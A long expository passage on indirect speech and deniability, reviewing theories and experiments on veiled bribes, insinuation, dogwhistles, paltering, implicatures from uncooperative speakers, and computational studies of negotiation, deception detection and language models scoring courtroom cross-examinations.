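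Lee and Pinker think that offering a bribe openly is also emotionally hard. Their example is a writer whose magazine sent him to bribe his way into restaurants without a reservation. He didn't risk prison by slipping money to a maître d', but he dreaded the job and imagined the man snapping, "How dare you insult me?" He always made the offer indirectly, with a question like "Is there any way to shorten my wait?"

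To explain his dread, they use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people sort their relationships into a few distinct kinds. Family and close friends share freely, superiors take what their rank allows, and acquaintances trade favours or goods. Behaviour that suits one kind of relationship is awkward in another. A dinner guest who offered to pay his hosts would offend them, even though the payment would be fair. Diners normally accept that the maître d' seats people as he pleases, and a bribe treats the table as something for sale. An open offer gets the diner a table if the maître d' is willing to sell, and causes a scene if he isn't. A hint also gets the table if the maître d' is willing, but if he isn't, the diner just waits as usual. The diner is therefore in the same position as the driver.

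Politeness is another possible explanation for hinting. In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers are more indirect when the listener is more powerful or less familiar, or when the request is a greater imposition. Lee and Pinker had 114 people read four stories online and choose what the speaker would probably say. In one story, a new employee needs a colleague's help with a statistical analysis, and the researchers varied the colleague's rank, how well the two know each other, and how long the help would take.

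| What the speaker wants | Participants who expected a hint |
|---|---|
| Help with an analysis (eight versions) | 21–34% |
| To bribe a police officer | 58% |
| To threaten a student with losing a scholarship | 86% |
| To sleep with a colleague after a dinner date | 91% |

Even when the employee had to ask a supervisor he hardly knew for three hours of the supervisor's time, 60 per cent of participants expected an apologetic but explicit request. Participants rated the couple on the date as closer and far more equal than the employee and supervisor, so neither distance nor power can explain why nearly everyone expected the man on the date to hint. When asked how much of an imposition the man's request would be, 48 per cent chose "don't know". Lee and Pinker point out that the answer depends on whether the woman wants to sleep with him.

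The experiment separates politeness from hinting fairly well, but it does not show that uncertainty about the listener produces the hints. People are also reluctant to state bribes, threats and propositions openly, whoever is listening.

Hints can also protect people in less risky conversations. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a "loophole" theory, in which speakers stay vague so that they can retract a meaning if someone challenges it. A guest who calls the soup "not amazing" may mean it was bad. If the cook looks hurt, the guest can insist it was perfectly good, saving his reputation and the friendship.

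Marina Terkourafi argued in *The Puzzle of Indirect Speech* that hints can have a friendlier purpose. In her example, a mother tells her grown-up daughter, "The baby is going to the other room." Terkourafi thinks the mother is emphasising how much the two already share. In his reply, *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation* (2011), Pinker suggests that she may simply be passing on information. If she does mean it as a request, he thinks she is avoiding an order because she no longer has authority over her daughter. He proposes testing this in cultures where parents keep their authority for life, since orders should sound more natural there.

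Terkourafi and Pinker disagree in the same way about bosses who hint. Terkourafi thinks the hint makes the boss's rank part of the common ground, whereas Pinker thinks it lets both people talk as if they were equals. Pinker's view is more convincing here, since a boss who wanted to emphasise rank could just give an order. But he concedes that indirect speech requires some cooperation and can serve several functions. The mother is not guarding against a hostile listener, so the model of the driver and the officer explains little about her case.

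### When nobody is fooled

Almost all adults understand that an invitation to come up and see someone's etchings is a sexual one. Lee and Pinker offer three reasons to hint even in cases like this, where the listener knows what the speaker wants, the speaker knows that, and there seems to be nothing left to deny.

One reason is that people may treat certainty as a landmark. Hints can be more or less obvious, but two people are either just friends or they are not, so they need an agreed point at which the relationship changes. If that point is an explicit proposition, anything short of it leaves the friendship intact. Another reason is that people gossip, and an explicit proposition means the same thing when someone repeats it, while a hint may depend on the tone of voice and the look that went with it.

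The last reason is that a hint does not create common knowledge of the request, so it can keep the request out of the common ground. Suppose Harry asks Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. She knows what he wanted, and he knows she has turned him down. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she is naive, and Harry may wonder whether Sally thinks he can't take a hint, so they can go on as friends. If he had asked her outright for sex, neither could pretend to the other that nothing had happened.

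Lee and Pinker asked 31 Harvard students how certain the characters in such stories would be. All but one thought the officer would be 100 per cent sure about an open bribe, while most thought the officer would be 99 per cent sure about a thinly veiled one. The size of the gap means little, because the questionnaire offered "virtually certain" (99 per cent) and "absolutely certain" (100 per cent) as separate choices. But the students clearly distinguished an obvious hint from an open offer.

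Participants also said how sure the officer would be that the driver knew the officer had understood, and so on through five levels. For hints, certainty fell at each level, partly because Lee and Pinker multiplied the answers for successive levels together. If someone is 90 per cent sure at each of five steps, the product is 59 per cent. For an open bribe, strikingly, the answers stayed near 100 per cent throughout, even though the later questions were hard to follow.

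The results gave less support to Lee and Pinker's prediction that people would become less sure what a hint meant as gossip about it spread. Participants thought that the woman's friend, hearing about a sexual hint second-hand, would be more sure of its meaning than the woman herself. They also thought that the man would overestimate how sure the friend was. Hints may therefore protect people from gossip less than the theory predicts, though only the open proposition left nobody in any doubt.

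Missing common knowledge can't explain every case either. Lee and Pinker describe a scene in the film *Schindler's List* in which Schindler empties a satchel of diamonds in front of an SS commandant to get his workers released. The commandant replies, "I'm not saying that I am accepting them," adds that he is not comfortable with them on the table, and puts them in his pocket. It is hard to believe that either man is still unsure what the other knows, even though the commandant has not explicitly accepted the bribe.

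The philosopher Elisabeth Camp's 2018 account of *insinuation* fits this scene better. She defines it, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Maciej Witek, as communicating an attitude "off-record" while leaving the main point unstated. The record here is closer to what either person can hold the other to than to what they both know.

In an example from Pinker and colleagues, a mobster compliments a shopkeeper on his store and adds, "Would be a real shame if something happened to it." He wants the shopkeeper to understand the threat and to see that he meant it. If the shopkeeper says, "So you're threatening me," the mobster can reply that he was admiring the shop, and the shopkeeper has to argue about what the mobster meant. If the mobster had said, "Pay me or I'll burn it down," the shopkeeper would only have to quote him to show that he had made a threat.

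Witek sees a tension in this definition. In Grice's tradition, to communicate something is to intend the listener to recognise that very intention, so communication is open, while going off the record seems to require hiding something. The tension is milder if openness concerns what the two people know and the record concerns what they can cite against each other. The mobster does not hide his meaning from the shopkeeper, but he avoids the words that would settle an argument about it.

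Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, argues that speakers are accountable for an off-record message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. Lee and Pinker give the example of a stranger who tells the foreman of the jury in a mob trial, "You have a wife and kids. We know you'll do the right thing." It is hard to think of an innocent reason for mentioning the wife and kids. As *Communication and deniability* points out, speakers can in theory always deny an implied meaning, but some denials are far more credible than others.

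When nobody in the conversation is fooled, deniability requires that the words have another interpretation a reasonable person could defend, and that somebody has a reason to go along with it. The person who goes along with it could be a judge who needs proof, or the listener, who may want to keep a friend.

Not everyone who insinuates wants to deny it later. Monaco, in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, points out that the usual explanations assume that the speaker intends to use the deniability against a listener who may not cooperate. But *Communication and deniability* gives "Handsome armour. Not a scratch on it" as an example of insinuation, and here the speaker probably wants everyone in the room to understand the suggestion that the man wearing it has never fought.

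### One remark, two audiences

Unlike the driver, who talks to one officer of an unknown kind, a politician often talks to several kinds of people at once. A *dogwhistle* is an expression that carries a second message to part of the audience, while the rest hear only the ordinary meaning. The name comes from a high-pitched whistle that dogs can hear and people can't.

Suppose a candidate's speech includes a phrase from a hymn that only members of one church know. To everyone else it is a pleasant turn of phrase. Church members think at first that there is a 30 per cent chance that the candidate shares their faith. They also know that half of the politicians who share it use this phrase, compared with 2 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to

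(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Listeners who think that anyone might use the phrase stay at 30 per cent. The members can then reinterpret the rest of the speech. If the candidate promises to "protect families", they may take this to mean the policies that their church supports. This reasoning resembles that in models of partisan speakers, where the listener infers the speaker's bias along with the facts.

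On a rival explanation, the expression brings out associations that listeners already have, rather than telling them anything about the speaker. A candidate talks about "inner-city crime", and some listeners connect "inner city" with Black Americans and react to that, perhaps without noticing. They might object if the candidate mentioned race openly. This would be hustle in Beaver and Stanley's sense, since the effect does not depend on anyone recognising what the candidate is doing.

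The two explanations make different predictions if the audience learns that a speechwriter chose the words and the candidate didn't know their significance. Listeners who took the phrase as evidence about the candidate should change their minds, but those who reacted to an association have no reason to, because the association was their own. Both explanations may be right, but for different expressions or for different people hearing the same one.

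Dogwhistles also protect the speaker in a different way than veiled bribes do. The honest officer usually understands the bribe but can't prove it, whereas most of the people who would object to a dogwhistle don't notice it. This protection disappears as more people learn the code. A journalist who knows the hymn can draw the same inference as the church members without sharing their faith. Like the driver, the candidate then faces someone who understands, and has to fall back on saying that the words are just a nice phrase.

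### True but misleading words in court

How much a denial helps in court depends partly on the wording of the law. Patrick Thompson had mentioned only $110,000 of the $219,000 he borrowed. In *Thompson v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a misleading implication was not enough to violate a statute that forbids "any false statement". It had ruled similarly on Bronston's testimony.

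The government argued that "false" can mean "deceitful", and that "any" makes the statute broad. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a law about "any Ford owner" does not cover every car owner. He also pointed out that many other statutes forbid statements that are "false or misleading", so Congress knew how to include both. For example, the Securities Act of 1933 forbids obtaining property by leaving out facts whose absence makes a statement misleading. A half-truth that is legal in a conversation about a loan may therefore be illegal in the sale of shares.

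The Court left judges free to consider context, and Justice Alito wrote that context can make a literally true statement false or a literally false one true. In one of his examples, a father regularly complains that his teenage son never helps around the house. When the boy does almost nothing to rake the leaves, the father tells his wife, "As usual, Alex was a big help." The words are literally false, but she knows he is being ironic, so Alito counts the statement as true. If courts read statements this way, speakers can't always defend themselves by pointing to the literal meaning of their words.

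Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson saw little for the appeals court to do but uphold the verdict against Thompson, because the trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict him only if he had made a false statement, and they had convicted him. According to the notes of two government contractors, Thompson had also told them that the $110,000 was for home improvement. The money had gone to a law firm, and he did not argue that the claim about home improvement was true.

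## Experiments on implied meaning from opposed speakers

Asher and Lascarides relied on their own judgement of exchanges like Janet and Justin's, but experimenters have since tested similar ones on hundreds of people. The results are easy to misread because a listener may ignore an implicature for two reasons. He may not have *drawn* it, meaning he never noticed that the speaker was implying anything, or, like Justin hearing Janet's denial, he may have drawn it but not *believed* it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they record only what people do after hearing a remark.

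### Do listeners still draw implicatures from an opponent?

In *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*, Pouscoulous and Dulcinati describe an experiment on how listeners interpret uncooperative speakers. They note that Grice made no direct prediction about such speakers, but they derive one from his account. Listeners can't expect uncooperative speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires, so they should draw fewer implicatures from them. Dan Sperber and colleagues' theory of *epistemic vigilance* suggests instead that, because people monitor how far to trust what others tell them, they may understand an opponent's implicatures as well as a friend's but accept fewer of them.

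The researchers wrote five short stories in which the reader needs some information. In one, you are about to take an exam at work and can't remember whether you have to answer all the open questions. You ask a colleague who has just taken it, and she tells you you must answer some of them. In the helpful version, everyone gets a bonus if enough employees pass. In the rival version, only one person can pass. Each of 425 native English speakers read one version of one story and answered three yes-or-no questions. The last column of the table gives effect sizes calculated from the reported test statistics, where 0 means the two groups answered alike and 1 means they answered in opposite ways.

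| Question | What a "yes" indicates | Difference between the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Did she mean that you don't need to answer all of them? | The reader drew the implicature | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Is it possible that you must answer all of them? | The reader did not fully believe it | 0.29, more with a rival |
| Was she trying to mislead you? | The reader suspected deception | 0.40, more with a rival |

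People thought the rival and the helpful colleague meant "not all" about equally often, but they were more inclined to doubt the rival. Justin reacts to Janet in the same way.

With this many people, the experiment could have missed a real gap of up to about 13 percentage points in the first row. The question also spells out the implicature, so someone who hadn't thought of it might agree once they saw it. The experiment therefore shows that people recognise what a rival is implying when asked about it, but not how often they would notice it unprompted.

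Dulcinati and Pouscoulous's *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game* seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. In its card game, 140 people saw two cards at a time and tried to pick the winning one from another player's description. The other player was a computer program. Some descriptions were true of only one card. Others, such as "On the winning card most of the objects are lamps", were true of both, but their implicature, "not all", was true of only one. Some participants had a partner whose goal was for them to win, others had an opponent whose goal was for them to lose, and a third group had an opponent who was not allowed to lie.

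Participants chose the card that fitted the implicature less often with either kind of opponent than with a partner. When the opponent could lie, their choices were no different from guessing. This fits the disappearance of implicature that Pouscoulous and Dulcinati derived from Grice, but guessing doesn't show that a listener missed the implicature. Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019) report that, in a 2018 study of this kind by Dulcinati, listeners also treated an opponent's plain assertions as false half the time. They had surely understood the assertions but were ignoring them, which is sensible in a zero-sum game. Pryslopska found a similar drop with uncooperative speakers in 2013, but those participants also had to choose between options, so they too may have either missed the implicatures or understood and ignored them.

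Real opponents also vary in how much they want to mislead a particular listener. In *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, Gotzner (2026) showed about 120 Republican and Democratic voters short statements attributed to Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, four days before the 2024 election. The voters judged, for example, whether a candidate who called something "likely" meant "likely but not certain". The study used 70 such word pairs, and on average voters endorsed the implicature 14 percentage points more often when the candidate was from their own party.

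Gotzner says that the study can't show whether voters drew fewer implicatures from the other side or merely accepted fewer. The question was about what the candidate meant, which favours the first explanation, but voters may not have separated this from what they were willing to believe. They still endorsed implicatures 19 points more often for the opposing candidate than people in an earlier study had for speakers called John or Mary. Gotzner attributes this to the power of politicians, though differences between the two groups of participants might also explain it.

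She also describes a 2018 study by Mazzarella and colleagues in which the speaker's motive is kindness rather than rivalry. People who read "Some people hated your speech" drew the implicature that not everyone did as often as people who read a flattering version, but they were less likely to accept it. A speaker who may be softening bad news thus has the same effect as a rival, which suggests that people can draw an implicature without believing it even when there is no conflict.

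### Speakers who only hold something back

Many opponents don't lie but withhold some of what they know. A game-show host does this too, which creates a puzzle for Griceans. "June visited Frankfurt or Düsseldorf" normally suggests that she didn't visit both and that the speaker doesn't know which she visited. The usual account derives both inferences from Quantity, since a fully informative speaker would have said "both" or named the city. But if a host says, "There is money in box 20 or box 25", nobody concludes that the host doesn't know which. If that inference disappears because Quantity no longer applies, "not both" should disappear too.

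In *Implicating in semi-cooperative contexts*, Marty, Romoli and colleagues tested this on 202 people, building on an earlier experiment by Agyemang. In the game, five of a hundred boxes contain a million dollars. After the host gives a hint, a contestant opens box 20 and wins. The participant plays next and can open box 25 or any other box. Someone who inferred from the hint that boxes 20 and 25 don't both contain money should avoid box 25.

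Participants might also avoid it because they assume game shows avoid giving money away. So Marty and colleagues added a version in which five boxes drench the contestant in slime, which game shows do readily. Here the first contestant opens box 20 and gets slimed, so someone who inferred "not both" should think box 25 is safe. The table shows how many people chose as if they had made the inference.

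| The host's hint | Money game | Slime game |
|---|---|---|
| "box 20 or box 25" | 74% | 74% |
| "box 20 or box 25, or both" | 36% | 24% |

Both differences are large (0.87 and 1.15 standard deviations, by the researchers' estimates), although each percentage comes from only about 50 people. The participants had to bet on the inference, so they must have believed it as well as drawn it. Marty and colleagues propose that Grice's maxim of Quantity still applies in these games, in a more general form than the standard one. That is plausible for a host who has to give usable hints, but it is harder to see why a hostile witness would follow any version of Quantity.

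There is also evidence that cooperation helps people infer implied meaning. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, used descriptions such as "On the winning card, some of the symbols are stars". On the critical trials, participants saw one card on which every symbol was a star and one covered card. Choosing the covered card showed that they had inferred "not all" from "some". Half the participants believed the descriptions came from other players who had seen both cards and wanted to help. The rest read the same descriptions with no mention of an author.

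A helpful author roughly doubled the odds that people chose the covered card, both in the main experiment (195 people) and in a follow-up (110 people). These authors were also well informed, though, and either trait could explain the effect. The result supports the Gricean view that listeners think about the speaker's attitude. But the comparison was with no author rather than an opponent, so the experiments don't show what happens when listeners think the speaker is against them.

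These studies count against a Gricean who thinks that listeners must presume cooperation before they can draw an implicature. The exam story is the best evidence, because it is the only experiment here with a rival speaker in which participants were asked separately what she meant and whether it might be false. But it doesn't count against Berstler's view that a speaker need only appear to cooperate, since the rival's reply looks exactly like a helpful one. To test Berstler's account against Asher and Lascarides's, experimenters would need a speaker who doesn't try to look helpful, like the person who shouts "Screw you, I was at work all day!" when asked about some missing keys.

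### Do speakers use implicatures to mislead?

Franke and colleagues had participants describe the cards. Each of 103 players saw a card with a green border and one with a red border, and chose one of three endings for the sentence "The green card is the card where…". One ending pointed to the green card, one pointed to the red card, and one didn't distinguish between them. The partner couldn't see the colours and had to find the green card. Some players earned a bonus when the partner succeeded, and others when the partner chose the red card. The partner was again a program, and players learned how it behaved in a practice round with feedback.

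| Condition | The player wants the partner to choose | How the partner responds | Best ending | Players who learned this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | green | trusts the description | points to green | 39 of 39 |
| Competitive, trusting partner | red | trusts the description | points to red | 19 of 33 |
| Competitive, suspicious partner | red | does the opposite | points to green | 19 of 31 |

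The practice round used only "all" and "none", so players could point to the wrong card only by lying. The main test added cases where pointing to a card depended on an implicature. Some implicatures came from the word "some" or a number. Others were *ad hoc*, meaning that the alternatives came from the situation rather than the vocabulary. For example, if one box contains a hat and another contains a hat and a scarf, "the box with a hat" implies the one without a scarf.

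Players who had learned the game mostly chose the best ending in the new cases too, so they had worked out for themselves that they could mislead with implicatures. They were usually less consistent with "some" and ad hoc implicatures than with plain assertions. The exception was players who, according to a separate test, expected their partner to draw implicatures. With a trusting partner, these players misled through implicatures about as readily as they lied. But there were only 25 of them across all three conditions, too few to rule out a modest difference.

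The suspicious partner is the more informative case. To mislead him with "some", a player has to expect that he will understand it to suggest "not all", disbelieve that, and choose the other card. A player who thought that suspicion stops people from drawing implicatures would have no reason to try this. The players who expected implicatures used "some" in this way about as reliably as they used "all" and "none". They were therefore acting on the distinction between drawing an implicature and believing it, although the practice round had taught them that this partner always did the opposite of what they suggested.

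These results show what people can do once they understand the game. Franke and colleagues set aside the 26 competitive players who didn't learn it, about 40 per cent of the total, and those players' choices followed no clear pattern.

### Does misleading with true words work?

The describers' game can't show whether real listeners would have been misled, because the partner was a program. The earlier card game gives some evidence. When the rules forbade the opponent to lie, participants chose the card that fitted the implicature more often than chance, though less often than with a partner. They should have chosen the card that didn't fit it, because an opponent who can't lie and wants you to lose will say "most" when the winning card shows only lamps, so that you choose the wrong one.

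Participants who knew that the opponent could lie were harder to exploit because they ignored what the opponent said. A rule against lying can therefore make listeners more vulnerable to misdirection, because listeners who rightly trust the words may also trust what the words suggest. The creditor's lawyer had some reason to think that Bronston wouldn't lie under oath, which may have made the reply about Zurich more persuasive. However, people don't always fall for misdirection. In the stick contest, judges who expected contestants to show their best evidence discounted a weak stick even though it was real.

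In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied how people mislead with true statements in business and personal dealings. They call this *paltering* and distinguish it from merely keeping quiet. Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) gives the example of Bill Clinton's interview with Jim Lehrer about Monica Lewinsky. Lehrer asked, "You had no sexual relationship with this young woman?" Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." This was true because the relationship was over by then. Like Bronston, Clinton answered a question about the past with a convenient fact and relied on the listener to overlook the change of tense.

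The research involved more than 1,750 participants. According to Time magazine, over half the business executives surveyed in one study admitted to paltering. In a negotiation study, a buyer concealed commercial plans and a large budget by paltering or lying. According to the writer Alex Fradera, paltering paid off in the short term, but people who learned the truth didn't want to do business with the buyer again.

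Such negotiations are weaker evidence than the card games about whether implicatures survive without shared goals. A buyer and a seller want different prices, but the seller may still assume the buyer is being straightforward. A Gricean can then explain the deception in the usual way, as a quiet violation by someone the listener took to be cooperating. It is harder for a Gricean to explain the players who used "some" against a suspicious partner.

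### Are speakers held to what they implied?

People can hold a speaker to an implied message by calling it a lie, punishing the speaker for it, or treating it as an answer the speaker can't take back. The experiments give different results for the first two.

The rule against lying in the card game indirectly tests whether people think a false implicature is a lie. If they did, they should have trusted the truthful opponent's implicatures as much as the opponent's assertions, but they trusted the implicatures less. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous conclude that people consider false implicatures to be lies to some extent, but less so than false assertions. However, some people may not draw a given implicature even from a friend, and this alone would make the implicatures look less trusted.

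Participants also trusted the truthful opponent's scalar implicatures, from "some" and "most", more than the ad hoc ones. With a helpful partner there was no significant difference, so the researchers suggest that people are readier to call a false scalar implicature a lie than a false ad hoc one. If so, Bronston's reply committed him less than a scalar implicature would have. No scale of words connects "the company had an account" with "I had one", so the listener has to find the contrast in the question. This fits Asher and Lascarides's verdict that his implied denial was unsafe. But nearly everyone may have chosen correctly with a partner, which would hide any difference between the two kinds of implicature.

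When Wiegmann and colleagues asked people directly, the answers suggested that some deceptive implicatures do count as lies. The linguist Danny Fox made a similar point about the game show before anyone tested it. He thought that if both boxes held money, a contestant could fairly complain that the host had been wrong to say "box 20 or box 25".

Saying only true things seems to give palterers little protection from punishment. In the negotiation study, people who discovered the deception judged the palterer as harshly as the liar. This is compatible with the card game results, because people can condemn someone for misleading them without thinking that a rule against lying forbids it.

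The harsh judgements show that the buyers had conveyed something beyond their literal words. A Gricean can accept this if the sellers had trusted the buyers. Justin's anger at Janet is harder for a Gricean to explain, because he suspected her all along. The negotiation study did not test people who had been suspicious from the start.

It also leaves open whether the implied message becomes a public commitment in Asher and Lascarides's sense. The people the buyers deceived were angry, but someone can be angry about a hint that was never on the record. To test the idea of safety, an experimenter could show some people Bronston's actual reply and others the version with "Only my company", then ask whether he could later admit to a personal account without contradicting himself. Asher and Lascarides predict that people will say yes for the first reply and no for the second, whether or not they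 believed him.

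## Strategic dialogue in transcripts and in language models

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance who opposes whom and what a remark could imply. To apply the theories to real conversations, they have to work this out from transcripts, usually by asking people to label each line. The labels can then be used to test computer programs.

### Programs that bargain and detect deception

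Asher, Lascarides and their colleagues labelled the links between remarks, and the kind of act each remark performs, in the chat of people playing Settlers of Catan, the game in which a player with two clay claimed to have none. IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, lists the publications of their project, STAC, including a 2016 description of the corpus and several papers on the preferences that players reveal. For example, a player who offers wheat for clay shows that she would rather have clay, unless she is bluffing. In 2013 Cadilhac and colleagues used such negotiations to predict the players' trades.

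Other members of the project trained programs to bargain through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many moves and gradually favours those that earn rewards. By 2016 one of their systems also estimated its opponent's preferences. Sicilia, Healy and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue*, trace this kind of work back to a 1994 paper on talking for commercial advantage. David Traum and colleagues studied negotiation in 2008, and in 2011 Georgila and Traum used reinforcement learning to teach programs to negotiate. Most of these designers assumed they knew what the other party wanted.

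Sicilia and colleagues built a game in which a program has to work out whether its partner is cooperating. A questioner and an answerer look at the same picture, and only the answerer knows which object in it is the target. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions, then guesses both the target and whether the answerer was trying to help. The researchers paid people to mislead an automated questioner that had learned the game from cooperative players, and collected 3,746 dialogues. The questioner found the target in 19 per cent of them, whereas similar questioners with helpful answerers succeed about 52 per cent of the time. Some people gave the opposite of the true answer, and others answered as if a different object were the target. In 19 per cent of the dialogues, the person gave the same answer to every question.

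Sicilia and colleagues argue that a questioner doesn't need special questions to expose such people, because they give themselves away by preventing progress. Let *p* be the proportion of uncooperative answerers, and *e* the questioner's error rate in finding the target when the answerer is helpful. Their theorem compares two ways of guessing the target. If these are the same, and there is plenty of data, the error rate in spotting uncooperative answerers is at most about

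*p* + 2(1 − *p*)*e*

Getting better at finding targets lowers *e*, and therefore this limit. But the limit never falls below *p*, the error rate of a questioner who calls everyone cooperative. Using two different ways of guessing can tighten the limit, but the experiment supports the argument better than the theorem does. Questioners trained only to find the target were also much better than chance at spotting uncooperative answerers. Those trained only to spot uncooperative answerers became bad at finding the target.

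Someone who can answer only "yes", "no" or "not applicable" generally has to lie to mislead. Bronston could mislead his questioner with a true answer because he chose his own words.

### What an answer does for the witness

Zheng and colleagues studied witnesses who choose their own words. They collected cross-examinations from three American trials: the West Memphis Three murder case (1994), the O.J. Simpson murder trial (1995) and the fraud trial of two Enron executives (2006). The transcripts contain 4,452 turns, of which 3,325 are questions paired with answers and most of the rest are objections. Of the pairs, 2,025 come from the Simpson trial and only 74 from the Enron trial.

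Their method adapts the Jury's score from message exchange games, which they think fails to capture which side a reply helps. Richard Ofshe testified for the defence in the West Memphis case that the police had coerced a defendant's statement. The prosecutor asked whether he had found any sign that the officers yelled at or degraded the defendant, and Ofshe said no. Asked about leading questions, he replied that the officers had gone further and specified what the answers should be. Both replies are coherent, responsive and consistent, and neither rules out a win for his side, so the Jury's score gives them the same value, even though the first helps the prosecutor and the second helps the defence.

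Zheng and colleagues first identify what an answer commits the witness to, including what it implies, and then ask whether these commitments help the witness's side.

| Effect on the witness's side | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 1 | Asked whether he has a Swiss bank account, a suspect says that his company has one |
| Neutral | 0.5 | A witness gives her name |
| No commitment | −0.5 | Asked whether he is accusing other managers of fraud, a witness says, "Are you asking me?" |
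| Detrimental | −1 | Asked whether he has a Swiss bank account, a suspect says that his company gave him one |

The example of a beneficial answer in their instructions to annotators is close to Bronston's reply. It counts as beneficial because it implies that the suspect has no account of his own. The annotators therefore have to draw the implicature, but they don't have to decide whether anyone could hold the suspect to it. The score has no direct counterpart to Asher and Lascarides's distinction between safe and unsafe implicatures.

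How a witness answers also matters. Annotators rate each answer for relevance, clarity and truthfulness on four-point scales, and a rating in the worse half of a scale counts as breaking that maxim. Truthfulness here includes saying enough, so it covers Grice's maxim of Quantity as well as Quality. Relevance and clarity each have a weight of 0.4, and truthfulness has a weight of 0.2. The total weight of the maxims an answer breaks is *m*. Each answer then receives a benefit and a penalty.

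- A beneficial or neutral answer earns its value as a benefit, and its value times *m* as a penalty.
- A detrimental answer earns a penalty of 1 and a benefit of *m*, because a vague or indirect admission does less damage than a plain one.
- An answer with no commitment earns a penalty of 0.5 and no benefit.
- If an answer contradicts earlier testimony, the penalty grows by 0.2 times all the benefits the witness has earned so far.

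The last rule is less strict than the Jury's original score, which gives a witness nothing for the rest of the conversation after one contradiction.

### Scoring Ofshe's answers

The prosecutor asked Ofshe whether anything in the statement showed that the officers had told the defendant which of the boys had been castrated. If they had, the defendant's knowledge of this would prove little. Ofshe replied, "In their statements? Perhaps there is no such record." This concedes the prosecutor's point, so the answer is detrimental and gets a penalty of 1. But "perhaps" makes the answer unclear, so *m* is 0.4 and the answer also gets a benefit of 0.4. A plain "no" would have received the same penalty and no benefit.

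The table adds three other answers from the same testimony.

| What the prosecutor asked | Ofshe's answer | Effect | Benefit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was coercive? | The questions dictated the answers | beneficial | 1 | 0 |
| Did the record show that the officers supplied the detail? | Perhaps not | detrimental | 0.4 | 1 |
| Did an interview last three hours? | No, it lasted as long as the transcript took | neutral | 0.5 | 0.2 |
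| What coercive tactics did the police use? | He must first break the interrogation into parts | no commitment | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.9 | 1.7 |

To follow a whole examination, Zheng and colleagues keep running totals of the benefits and penalties. They standardise each total by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then take the difference. For the "perhaps" answer, the paper prints a result of 1.12, which would mean Ofshe was well ahead. This figure comes from swapping benefits with penalties and dividing by variances instead of standard deviations. The paper's formula gives about −0.44.

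If the analyst standardises within a single exchange, as in this example, the running score averages zero over that exchange, however well or badly the witness did. It can therefore show when a testimony got worse, but not whether one witness did better than another.

### Do the scores mean anything?

Three annotators, a journalist and two linguistics students, labelled about 800 turns from a juror's point of view. They all labelled one complete cross-examination of about 150 turns, then divided up the rest. On the shared part, their agreement about the type of commitment was 0.59, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Zheng and colleagues consider this reasonable for judgements about meaning.

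Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In one example, a suspect responds to the question about a Swiss account by saying that he has worked for the company for ten years. According to the instructions, this commits him to no answer, but the example is labeled "neutral" instead of "no commitment", which is a full point away.

The annotators also said which side had won each turn, but here their agreement was only 0.29. Zheng and colleagues tested whether an answer's benefit and penalty could predict each annotator's verdict. Each extra point of benefit multiplied the witness's odds of winning by about 4, and each extra point of penalty divided them by about 6. The predictions were right for 75 per cent of turns. Their AUC was 0.80, meaning that they correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of turns, one won by each side, 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked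 language models who had won, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.68.

This shows that the labels capture much of what the annotators thought about who was winning. It does not show that the scores predict verdicts in court, since the "outcome" is an annotator's opinion of a single turn. The same person supplied both the labels and the opinion, and someone who has just marked an answer as harmful to the witness is likely to say that the questioner won the turn. The comparison with Gemini is also uneven, because the researchers fitted the formula to the annotators' opinions, while the language models had to judge without examples.

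The formula worked better when annotators said that logical arguments had decided the turn, and worse when they mentioned emotion. This is expected, since the score is based only on what a witness says and how clearly they say it.

The transcripts do support one assumption that Berstler shares with Asher and Lascarides, that opponents usually look cooperative. Even under cross-examination, witnesses kept the maxims much more often than they broke them. Witnesses under cross-examination broke the maxims more often, and made more damaging admissions, than a witness questioned by a friendly lawyer, but that comparison depends on a single witness, the only one whose friendly examination the annotators also labelled.

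Zheng and colleagues chose the weights themselves and describe them as hypothetical. They use only four types of commitment, so confessing to the crime counts against a witness no more than a small concession does. Because they score each answer by its immediate effect, they miss traps that a lawyer sets ten questions in advance. They count "Are you asking me?" as a loss for the witness, though a witness might say it to gain time or to make the lawyer rephrase a dangerous question.

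### Language models as judges of testimony

Zheng and colleagues gave the annotators' task to twelve language models. They tested the models in pairs, with one model in each pair reasoning step by step before it answered. The pairs included GPT-4o-mini with o3-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off and on. The table compares the models' average agreement with the annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. The first three rows are rank correlations, and the others are agreement scores corrected for chance.

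| Judgement | Between annotators | Between models and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of an answer | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty of an answer | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running score | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Type of commitment | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Truthfulness | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models seem to be poor at judging whom an answer helps. They seem to be as good as people at noticing broken maxims, but this may be mostly because witnesses rarely break them. A model that never reports a violation will agree with the annotators nearly all the time, and the measure of agreement used here does not correct for this. In one of the West Memphis cross-examinations, all twelve models scored exactly 0.93 on truthfulness, most likely because every model marked every answer as truthful.

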